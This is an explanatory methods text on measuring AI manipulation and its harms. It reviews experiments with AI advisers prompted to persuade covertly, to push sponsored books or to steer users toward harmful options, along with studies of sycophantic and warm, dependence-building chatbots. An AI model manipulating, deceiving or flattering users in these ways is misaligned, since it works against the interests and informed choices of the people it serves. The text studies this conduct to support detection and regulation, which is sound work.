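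The questions were deliberately hard, and students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so people may be harder to sway on subjects they know better. Much of what a manipulative adviser tries to change also has no right answer. The driver's preference for tablet A is neither correct nor incorrect, and an adviser could make her feel guilty without making any of her factual beliefs less accurate. Questions with a right answer are therefore a good test of whether an AI deceives people but a poor test of manipulation through guilt or pressure.

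### Choices, from stated intentions to real money

Measures of choice differ in how much the choice costs the participant. The table lists five, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Measure | Cost to the participant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | None | Rating how likely you are to read a book in the next month |
| Hypothetical allocation | None, though more for one option means less for the other | Dividing an imaginary sum between two funds |
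| Click | A little time and effort | Clicking up to 100 times to raise money for a charity |
| Petition signature | Name, email address and future emails from campaigners | Signing a real petition |
| Real money | Money the participant could have kept | Donating part of a bonus |

People who say they intend to sign a petition lose nothing by saying so, even if they forget about it a minute later. If they have to type in their name and email address, some of those who merely felt agreeable will drop out. Measures can be ranked only roughly by how much commitment they require, because a person may give up 20 pence more readily than an email address.

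Some experiments ask participants which of two charities should receive a sum that they cannot keep. Their choice shows which charity they prefer, but neither option costs them anything, so this outcome does not belong at the bottom of the table even though it involves money.

A choice that takes little effort can also be important. An online order takes one click and could commit the driver to a year's supply of tablets. For a detector meant for shopping conversations, that click is the right outcome to measure, and a donation to charity would be a worse one even though it requires more of the person.

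### An experiment with real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both attitudes and costly acts. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. The first, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, and the second, in March 2026, had 9,950.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on causes such as proportional representation, the welfare of mother pigs and the right of asylum seekers to work. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation behind it on a seven-point scale. Most then talked to an AI prompted to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth instead had a neutral conversation on a topic such as recycling. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

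Participants then rated their support again and could choose to sign. To sign, they had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The table shows how much the persuasive conversations changed what people did, compared with the neutral ones.

| Outcome | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
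|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | not measured |
| Clicks to raise money, out of 100 | +2.3 | not measured |

The effect on signing was large for a seven-minute conversation, and it held across different petitions and AI models. The effect on clicks is much less certain, because it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. The participants were also paid and attentive, so the experiments show what happens when people talk to such an AI, but not how many people would choose to.

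In the 2026 experiment, the researchers compared eight persuasion strategies. The AI could, for example, stir up empathy and outrage, help people plan when and how to act, lead them through increasingly firm commitments, or ask them to imagine regretting doing nothing. One strategy relied on facts about the issue, another on facts about what one person's action achieves, and another let the AI combine all the techniques. Every strategy raised signing, from 16.2 points for facts about the issue to 23.7 points for the combined strategy.

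### Whether attitudes predict signatures

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether the versions of the AI that raised support most led to the most signatures. The 2025 experiment had 15 versions (five models with three types of prompt each), and the 2026 experiment had eight, one per strategy. Across versions, the effect on support and the effect on signing correlated at 0.05 in 2025 and 0.18 in 2026, and neither correlation was significant.

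Participants also rated how much they had learned from the conversation. Each version's average rating correlated with its effect on support at 0.87 in 2025 and 0.85 in 2026, but with its effect on signing at −0.15 and −0.16. The researchers concluded that attitudes and behaviour change through different mechanisms, and that studies which measure only attitudes may be misleading about how AI affects behaviour.

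The correlations between support and signing are weak evidence for this because each is calculated from very few data points, one for each version rather than one for each person. A standard way to compute a confidence interval is to transform the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of versions, then compute the limits on that scale and transform them back.

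| Experiment | Versions | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| 2026 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

The 2026 interval includes almost everything from a strong negative correlation to a strong positive one. With eight versions, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant. Combining both experiments narrows the interval only to between about −0.37 and 0.51. The experiments therefore provide no evidence of a correlation, but a moderate one remains quite possible.

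Sampling error also weakens these correlations. All eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, and some of the differences between them are due to chance. The test for differences between strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, and chance alone would produce about 7. This suggests that roughly 7 / 22.4, or 31%, of the variation in signing effects is noise, leaving a reliability of about 0.69. If the effects on support have a reliability of 0.9, which is a guess, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.5 × √(0.69 × 0.9) = 0.39. Chance can also inflate the correlation, because the same people supply both outcomes. A strategy that happened to get participants who were easier to persuade would do well on both.

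Other results from the experiments support the researchers' conclusion better. In the 2025 data, the confidence interval for the link between learning and support runs from about 0.65 to 0.96, and the interval for learning and signing runs from about −0.61 to 0.39. The two don't overlap, so the versions from which people felt they learned most seem to have been better at raising support than at winning signatures. The researchers also assigned the prompts at random, and in 2026, facts about the issue were among the best strategies for raising support and the worst for getting people to sign.

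The two effects also came from different groups, with support rising mainly among participants who had not supported the petition before and signing rising mainly among those who had. Someone who already fully agrees that asylum seekers should be allowed to work can't give a higher rating on a seven-point scale, but a conversation could still persuade her to sign. A check by the researchers suggests that the ceiling of the scale is not the only reason for the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

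On average, the conversations raised both attitudes and signing, so the two may still be related. The correlations only show that, in these experiments, a researcher who picked the version that changed attitudes most would not have found the one that won the most signatures. A detector checked only against attitudes could fail in the same way, since flagging the conversations that made existing supporters act would not count in its favor.

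### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured a choice much like the driver's. They asked 2,012 Americans who read eBooks to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. For each session, a computer marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, and the others talked to one of five AI models.

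This design is strong because the books were marked as sponsored at random. Sponsored books were on average no better or more suitable than the rest, so people who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time. The researchers also didn't need to ask about preferences beforehand, so participants couldn't anchor on an earlier answer.

The table shows how often people picked a sponsored book and how well they recognised the promotion. To measure recognition, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant reported no bias.

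| Condition | Picked a sponsored book | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI shows sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to an AI made little difference by itself, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% is not significant. Instructing the AI to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book to 61.2%. If 20% would have chosen one anyway, persuasion accounts for about two thirds of the sponsored books chosen in this condition.

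Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias when the AI openly tried to persuade them, and 14.6% did when it hid its intent. Those who noticed bias were usually right about the details. In the open condition, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Hiding the intent made the bias harder to notice and the AI less persuasive, because the AI praised the sponsored books less and described the others more fairly.

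The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The rough 95% confidence interval ranges from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so they may have helped somewhat. The researchers tested the labelled and hidden versions about two weeks after the other three, with new participants, which makes comparisons between the two sets slightly less reliable.

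After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the AI had convinced people rather than merely getting them to comply. That inference is too strong, because most people in every condition preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so few participants can have wanted their book much. With about 400 people per condition, the comparison could also miss a difference of 6 percentage points.

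The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points where the AI had only shown sponsored books first, and by an insignificant 1.2 points on the search page. So in the persuasion conditions, about one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up once they knew.

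(In the end, the researchers could not deliver the eBooks and paid participants the retail price. They discovered the problem only after collecting the data, so everyone had chosen in the belief that the book was real.)

The study also found that the tactics most strongly associated with picking a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing those books flatly. Outright false claims were rare. A detector built to flag guilt, fear and false urgency would miss a flat description of a rival product. However, the AI chose its tactics in response to each customer, so these associations may not be causal.

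### Which outcome fits which claim

The right outcome depends on what someone wants to claim about the detector.

| Claim about conversations with more flags | Suitable outcome |
|---|---|
| They change opinions more | Agreement from 0 to 100, compared with a neutral conversation, on issues that divide people |
| They win over more opponents | Share of initial opponents who change sides, compared with opponents in the control group |
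| They mislead people more | Confidence in claims with a known answer, where the AI argues for the truth in some conversations and against it in others |
| They make people act or buy more | The act itself, at its normal cost, with a randomly chosen target where possible |

The sponsored-book design can be used almost unchanged for a shopping detector. The shop could have its advisers promote tablet A to a random half of its customers and tablet B to the rest, and vary how manipulative the advisers are. It could then count the orders, without needing to ask anyone for an opinion.

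Testing a detector of political manipulation requires measuring both people's opinions and their actions. A supporter may finally sign a petition without any change in their opinion rating, and an opponent's rating may rise from 20 to 45 while they still refuse to sign. A developer with only ratings can claim that flagged conversations change opinions, but not yet that they change what people do.

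## Measuring wellbeing and harm to a person's interests

A changed belief or choice is an outcome harm only if it goes against the person's interest. For example, someone who signed a petition on the welfare of mother pigs after talking to an AI may be glad she did. To measure harm, researchers need a standard for what is in a person's interest, and their choice of standard can reverse the result.

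### Three standards of harm

Researchers can compare a decision with what the person wanted before the conversation. Suppose the bus driver said on Monday that she would rather lie awake for an hour than feel groggy on the morning shift. If an adviser gets her to order tablet A on Tuesday, the order goes against what she said she wanted. Researchers can also write the options so that one clearly meets the person's needs best, and count any other choice as harmful. Or they can measure participants' wellbeing over the following weeks and compare it with a control group's.

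It is hard to judge by any of the three whether manipulation harms a smoker when it scares him into quitting. Suppose a health chatbot falsely tells a 50-year-old man who mentions a cough that people with his symptoms die within two years unless they stop smoking. He is terrified and never smokes again.

If researchers judge harm by a smoker's prior preferences, the result depends on which preference they recorded. On the morning of the conversation he wanted a cigarette, but he may also have wanted to be a non-smoker by Christmas. If he had weighed the risks and decided to keep smoking, quitting counts as a harm even if it adds ten years to his life.

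The answer is clearer when a study defines one option as better from the start. By that standard, the chatbot did him no harm, because quitting is better for his health. But this relies on the researchers' ranking of health above pleasure, which he may not share. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that frightened people out of riding motorbikes would have done them no harm either.

If researchers go by later wellbeing, the answer depends on when they measure it. In the first weeks he is irritable, sleeps badly and expects to die, so a four-week trial would record harm. A five-year trial would probably record a benefit. Even if he benefited by every standard, the chatbot would still have lied to him, which is process harm.

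Prior preferences seem the best standard for matters of taste, and researchers can record them before the AI can alter them. For purchases where the needs and the budget are clear, a suitable standard is whether people choose the option that the study designed to be better. Wellbeing is a suitable measure for months of companionship with a chatbot, where no single decision is at stake.

### Advisers with hidden incentives

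In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants each worked through three hypothetical situations, all financial or all emotional, with an adviser based on GPT-4o. Each situation had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best.

In the financial situations, participants took the place of a shopper who wanted a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or a website for clothes. The best option met the shopper's stated needs within the budget. The other three were:

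- a suspiciously cheap product that was available only by pre-order and had few or no reviews
- a product that exceeded both the needs and the budget
- a product with a low initial price and a subscription that eventually cost more than the budget

In the emotional situations, the person was dealing with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work. The best option was active coping (taking specific steps, looking for other ways to see the problem and seeking support), which earlier research links to less anxiety and depression. The alternatives were avoiding the problem, venting and self-blame.

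The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three advisers. The first, a neutral adviser, had instructions to act for the user's benefit. The second had a hidden incentive to promote one of the harmful options. Its prompt offered 100 points if the participant chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same incentive and a list of established manipulation tactics. Participants rated all four options on a 10-point scale, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the participant's choice.

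| Share of decisions that shifted | Neutral adviser | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden incentive raised harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of situation, and the list of tactics had no detectable further effect. In emotional conversations, the adviser with the list appealed to pleasure in 45.8% of its responses and to guilt in only 5.1%. A detector for guilt and false urgency would have flagged little of what it wrote.

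The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral financial adviser, and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the one with a hidden incentive, which would reduce the gap from 33 percentage points to 27. Each group had only about 39 people, who made three decisions each. If each person had shifted the same way all three times, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 33-point gap would run from 12 to 54 points. On any reasonable reading there is an effect, but it could be anywhere from moderate to very large.

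The researchers also counted moves from one harmful option to another as "harmful shifts", so a participant who gave up the subscription for the overpriced product counts as harmed, even though the change may not have left them worse off.

More than a quarter of financial decisions shifted to a harmful option even with the neutral adviser. Sabour and colleagues suspect biases in the model, but participants may also have disagreed with the researchers about what was best. Some people gladly exceed a budget for a better fitness tracker. The emotional options are even more debatable, because research on coping describes what helps on average, and avoiding a particular friend may be wise. Such disagreements could explain the neutral adviser's high rate, but not why the other two advisers had much higher rates with the same options.

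Most participants described their adviser as helpful. In the financial situations, 97.5% said so of the neutral adviser, 86.8% of the one with a hidden incentive and 78.9% of the one that also had tactics. The figures for the emotional situations were 87.1%, 86.4% and 75.6%. Some participants mentioned ulterior motives without being asked. In the financial situations, 13.2% did so for the adviser with a hidden incentive and 28.9% for the one with tactics, compared with under 10% for both in the emotional situations. More people may have been suspicious without writing it down. Even so, judging the advisers by user feedback would have revealed little wrong with one that steered most of its users badly.

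### Four weeks with a chatbot

Nobody in that experiment bought anything or lived with the consequences. To learn how chatbots affect people's lives, researchers have to follow participants for longer.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), names three of the scales used in the trial: the ULS-8 for loneliness (1 to 4), the ADS-9 for emotional dependence (1 to 5) and the PCUS for problematic use (1 to 5). A fourth scale measured contact with other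 people from 0 to 5.

The differences between conditions were tiny. After adjustment for daily use, people with the neutral voice ended up less lonely than those with text (regression coefficient −0.04). People assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than those given a free choice (coefficient 0.03). Both effects are smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, whether the coefficients are in scale points or standard deviations.

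Adjusting for time spent is a problem because it would hide any harm that voice chatbots did by keeping people talking. People with a voice chatbot used it for longer (5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), and longer use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. The researchers did not assign people to use the chatbot more, so longer use may not have caused the loneliness. People who became lonelier during the month may have turned to the chatbot as a result.

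Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks across all conditions, and so did contact with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both declines. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so any dependence that developed in that week counts as part of the starting level, which averaged only 1.45 out of 5.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. They altered the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions and showed interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five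 to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Participants completed four established questionnaires before and after the trial: the WHO-5 on general wellbeing, the PHQ-GAD-4 on depression and anxiety, the UCLA-8 on loneliness and the Lubben-6 on social connectedness. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

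| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points out of 100 | 3.2 to 8.5 |

The result for emotional health is precise enough to rule out all but very small average differences between warm and cold chatbots over a month, at least in the general population. But the warm versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, even as they became less appealing. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

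Talking about emotions instead of politics lowered emotional health by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether this was a real decline, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people from a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. The people who discussed emotions did about as well as this group, and the people who discussed politics did better. They suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that would do more good elsewhere, but this explanation is tentative because they did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

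### Advice that agrees with the user

A chatbot can also harm people's interests by telling them what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. They then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7.

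| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |

After a critical reply from the AI, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% after a sycophantic reply. Participants also rated the sycophantic AI as better and more trustworthy, and were more willing to use it again.

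Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Their results show how endorsement differs from criticism, but not how much of the difference comes from endorsement making people more stubborn. It is also unclear whether the participants were harmed under any of the three standards. In the imagined disputes, the standard was whether strangers judged that the person had behaved badly, so the main victim may be the friend who never gets an apology. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, and someone who stops apologising to a bullying brother may be better off for it.

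Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study with a fairer comparison. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about arguably unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations). They did not spend less time with others, and their general mood was no different.

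Social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, and the researchers measured many other outcomes, so the result needs replication. The sycophantic AI also made people more inclined to act on its advice, and a mood scale would not show whether someone had ended a friendship she should have kept.

Following an AI's advice may have no measurable effect on wellbeing. *Tailored to you* (Ungless et al., 2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. According to the study's title, this did not improve their wellbeing.

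### Why wellbeing is a difficult criterion

Most wellbeing effects in these trials were under a tenth of a standard deviation. Part of the reason is dilution, since one bad decision is a small part of a life. Suppose manipulation makes 20 more customers in every 100 choose tablet A, and 30% of them feel groggy. On the WHO-5, people rate five statements from 0 to 5, one of them about waking up fresh and rested, and researchers multiply the total by four to get a score out of 100. If grogginess lowers that one rating by a point, the average score falls by

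0.20 × 0.30 × 4 = 0.24 points

If wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 20, a difference of about 0.24 points between groups is 0.012 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 39,000 people per group, even if they measured wellbeing beforehand and the two scores correlated at 0.8.

They could instead ask people whether they felt groggy in the morning. If half of the control group takes tablet A, and tablet B never causes grogginess, the share of groggy people rises from 15% to 21%. About 640 people per group would be enough to detect that rise. A specific harm is far easier to measure than general wellbeing if researchers know which harm to look for. They can know this for a sleeping tablet, but it is much harder for a companion chatbot, which could affect someone's friendships, work or sleep.

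Harms and benefits can also take longer to appear than a trial lasts. A four-week trial would not capture the extra years of life a smoker gains by quitting or the gradual loss of a friendship, and it may also miss dependence that builds over years. Whether people's attitudes last is a separate question, because a purchase or a quarrel can have consequences that outlast the belief behind it.

Satisfaction is much quicker to measure, but it can be high even when an AI acts against a person's interests. Participants trusted the sycophantic AI more, and most of Sabour and colleagues' participants found the manipulative advisers helpful. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three AIs, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it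 gave the most useful advice. A company that used satisfaction as its outcome measure could reward the behaviour it wanted to detect.

Harmful dependence is hard to measure because dependence can feel pleasant and need not be harmful. People also depend on their friends and miss them. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for people who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, and classified 23% of participants this way. About 25% would show this pattern if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random, so the percentage is less informative than the comparison between versions of the AI. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, although the evidence for this was not strong (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test).

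A pleasant dependence also affects the standard people use to judge it. The warm chatbots made people want more AI companionship, so after a month with one, a person may sincerely say that it is good for her, partly because the month changed what she wants. Her preferences from before the trial are free of that influence, but they may be out of date if she has since learned something about herself. Researchers could record her preferences before and after the trial and report where they differ.

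### The harm condition in the EU AI Act

Measuring harm has practical importance under European law. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

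A persuasion experiment with a control group can test whether people would otherwise have decided differently, but it can't show that the harm is significant. The Act's preamble refers to sufficiently important adverse effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and a fall of 0.19 points in social satisfaction is well below that threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, call for reading the prohibitions narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines (up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher). The guidelines also apply the prohibition to general-purpose chatbots, whose providers are expected to build in safeguards before release. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025),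 the guidelines require a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the distorted behaviour and the harm.

No ethics committee would approve an experiment that was likely to cause harm on this scale. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical purchases, excluded people with physical or mental illness and told all participants the best options afterwards. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of their sycophancy experiments that they chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. These precautions are right, but they remove the people and situations in which significant harm is most likely. If a trial finds no serious harm among healthy volunteers with nothing at stake, a company can't infer that its product is safe for a lonely teenager or someone in debt.

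Researchers can work around this by combining two kinds of evidence, because the Act also covers harm that is only reasonably likely. An experiment can estimate how many more people choose a harmful option, and medical or financial records can show what usually happens to people who choose it. In the tablet example, if manipulation leads 20 more people in every 100 to buy tablet A, and the risk of grogginess is 30%, about six more people in every 100 will be groggy. This assumes that manipulated customers face the same risk as everyone else who takes the tablet. The estimate may be too low, because people with early shifts have good reason to avoid tablet A and may be the ones an adviser has to manipulate. If one of them drives a bus, the Act also covers harm to her passengers.

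## How long the effects last

Most persuasion experiments measure their effects within minutes of the conversation. If the bus driver prefers tablet A at nine in the evening and has changed her mind back by the weekend, the adviser may have won an order that night but will not affect what she buys next month. To find out how much of an effect remains, researchers contact participants again after a delay and calculate the retention ratio:

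retention ratio = effect at follow-up / effect straight after the conversation

Durability can be measured as the ratio of the later effect to the initial effect, where each effect is the difference between the treatment and control groups. A ratio of 1 means the effect has not faded, 0.4 means 40% of it remains, and a ratio above 1 means it has grown. The ratio matters for a manipulation detector because manipulative and honest persuasion may fade at different rates. If they do, a detector that predicts the effect after ten minutes may fail to predict it after a month.

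### How a follow-up works

At follow-up, participants answer the same questions on the same scale, without talking to the AI again first. The control group has to answer too, because opinions also change with the news and the season.

Some people never reply to the invitation, and those who do may have reacted differently to the conversation in the first place. In the hypothetical tablet study, the adviser moved preferences by 9 points. Suppose 60% of each group return after a month, and the effect among them is now 6 points. Dividing 6 by 9 gives a ratio of 0.67. But people who enjoyed the conversation may be both easier to persuade and more willing to come back. If the immediate effect was 12 points among those who returned and 4.5 among the rest, the average was still

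0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 9 points

The correct ratio is then 6 / 12 = 0.5. Researchers therefore need to recompute the immediate effect using only the people who return.

The effects of manipulation are harder to follow up than those of ordinary persuasion. Sabour and colleagues told participants the best options at the end of their experiment, and Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored. After such a correction, a follow-up can only measure how much of the effect survives the correction. If researchers wait until the follow-up to correct a falsehood, participants spend weeks believing it. None of the follow-ups described below involved an AI instructed to use manipulative tactics such as guilt or false urgency, although in one of them the AI sometimes claimed to be human.

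### Uneven dropout

Recomputing the immediate effect does not help if different kinds of people drop out of each group. Suppose the adviser annoys stubborn customers and they ignore the invitation to the follow-up. The treatment group then contains fewer stubborn people than the control group, so the two groups are no longer comparable. This can happen even if the return rates are equal, since the control group may lose just as many people for other reasons.

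Researchers can reweight the people who return so that they resemble the original sample. If 80% of the people who first preferred tablet A return, each of them gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If only 40% of the people who first preferred tablet B return, each of them gets a weight of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. This corrects for the first preference and anything else the researchers measured, but not for traits they didn't measure, such as stubbornness.

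Bounds show how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose 160 of 200 people return from the treatment group and 140 of 200 from the control group. If the conversation made some people more likely to return and nobody less likely, about 20 people in the treatment group came back only because of it. Researchers can't tell which 20, so they compute the effect twice, first without the 20 highest final ratings in the treatment group and then without the 20 lowest. The two results are called Lee bounds. Apart from sampling error, the effect on people who would have returned from either group must lie between them. If both bounds are above zero, uneven dropout can't explain the effect.

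A simpler check is to assume that people who dropped out did not change their minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* for the small share of participants who dropped out after being assigned to a condition but before giving their final opinion, and the main results held.

### After two weeks

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI's moral arguments had a lasting influence. Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with an AI that argued either from moral rules or from consequences, then judged the dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate separately how strongly each person leaned towards rules and towards consequences.

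Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in their leaning towards consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, which gives retention ratios of 59% and 74%. The experiment had no group without a persuasive AI, so these ratios describe the gap between two persuasive AIs. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so remembering their earlier answers may have helped preserve the gap.

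Lyu and colleagues concluded that the leaning towards rules faded slightly while the leaning towards consequences remained stable, because only the first decline was statistically significant. This does not show that the two declines differed. The analysis covered 124 people, after 34 of the 160 recruits failed to complete all three sessions. With so few people, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 59% runs from about 12% to 106% if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. The errors are probably correlated, since the same people answered both times. That would narrow the interval, but 59% and 74% would still be hard to tell apart.

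Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, found no fading of the effect over the same period. They measured intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, by asking 400 Americans to rate six statements from 1 to 7. Half then had a 12-minute conversation in which an AI explained the idea and asked how it applied to their own lives. The other half had an equally long conversation about an unrelated topic.

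The conversation about humility raised scores by 0.187 points more than the unrelated one, and the difference was still 0.187 points two weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten report a retention ratio of 1.02, slightly above the 1.00 calculated from these rounded figures.

A ratio of 1.02 does not rule out substantial fading. The 95% confidence interval for the change between the two measurements runs from a fall of 0.091 points to a rise of 0.092. If the immediate effect was exactly 0.187, the true ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5. The AI in this experiment also encouraged people to examine a general attitude for themselves, and such an attitude may last longer than an opinion that an AI has argued them into.

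### After one to two months

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults discuss a political issue with an AI instructed to persuade them, then contacted them again a month later to measure how much of the effect remained. For GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect remained in a set of conversations covering ten issues, and 42% remained in a set covering several hundred. Both remaining effects were clearly above zero.

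More of the effect lasted in an experiment on immigration. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, assigned 5,198 people to a chatbot, a three-minute video of a teacher or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Participants rated three related policies on five-point scales, and 3,412 of them did so again five weeks later.

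| Treatment | Effect straight after (standard error) | Effect after five weeks (standard error) | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 (0.027) | 0.206 (0.032) | 57% |
| Video of a teacher | 0.349 (0.031) | 0.196 (0.038) | 56% |

The standard errors make it possible to estimate how precise the ratio is. Each effect's relative error is its standard error divided by the effect, which for the chatbot gives 0.027 / 0.363 = 7.4% straight after the conversation and 0.032 / 0.206 = 15.5% five weeks later. If the two errors are unrelated, then approximately

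relative error of the ratio = √(0.074² + 0.155²) = 17%

The standard error of the ratio is therefore 0.17 × 57%, or about 10 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 38% to 76%. If the two errors correlate at 0.5, the interval narrows to 42% to 72%. Although this experiment had thousands of participants and clear effects at both times, its results are consistent with an effect that loses a quarter of its size in five weeks and with one that loses more than half. If the immediate effects include the people who never returned, using the ratio also means assuming that those people had reacted like everyone else.

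In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI answered with evidence against it. Participants' belief fell, and the researchers found no sign that the reduction had faded two months later. This may be because a specific rebuttal is hard to forget once someone has accepted it, whereas people regularly hear arguments against any opinion they hold on immigration or taxes.

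### After five to ten months

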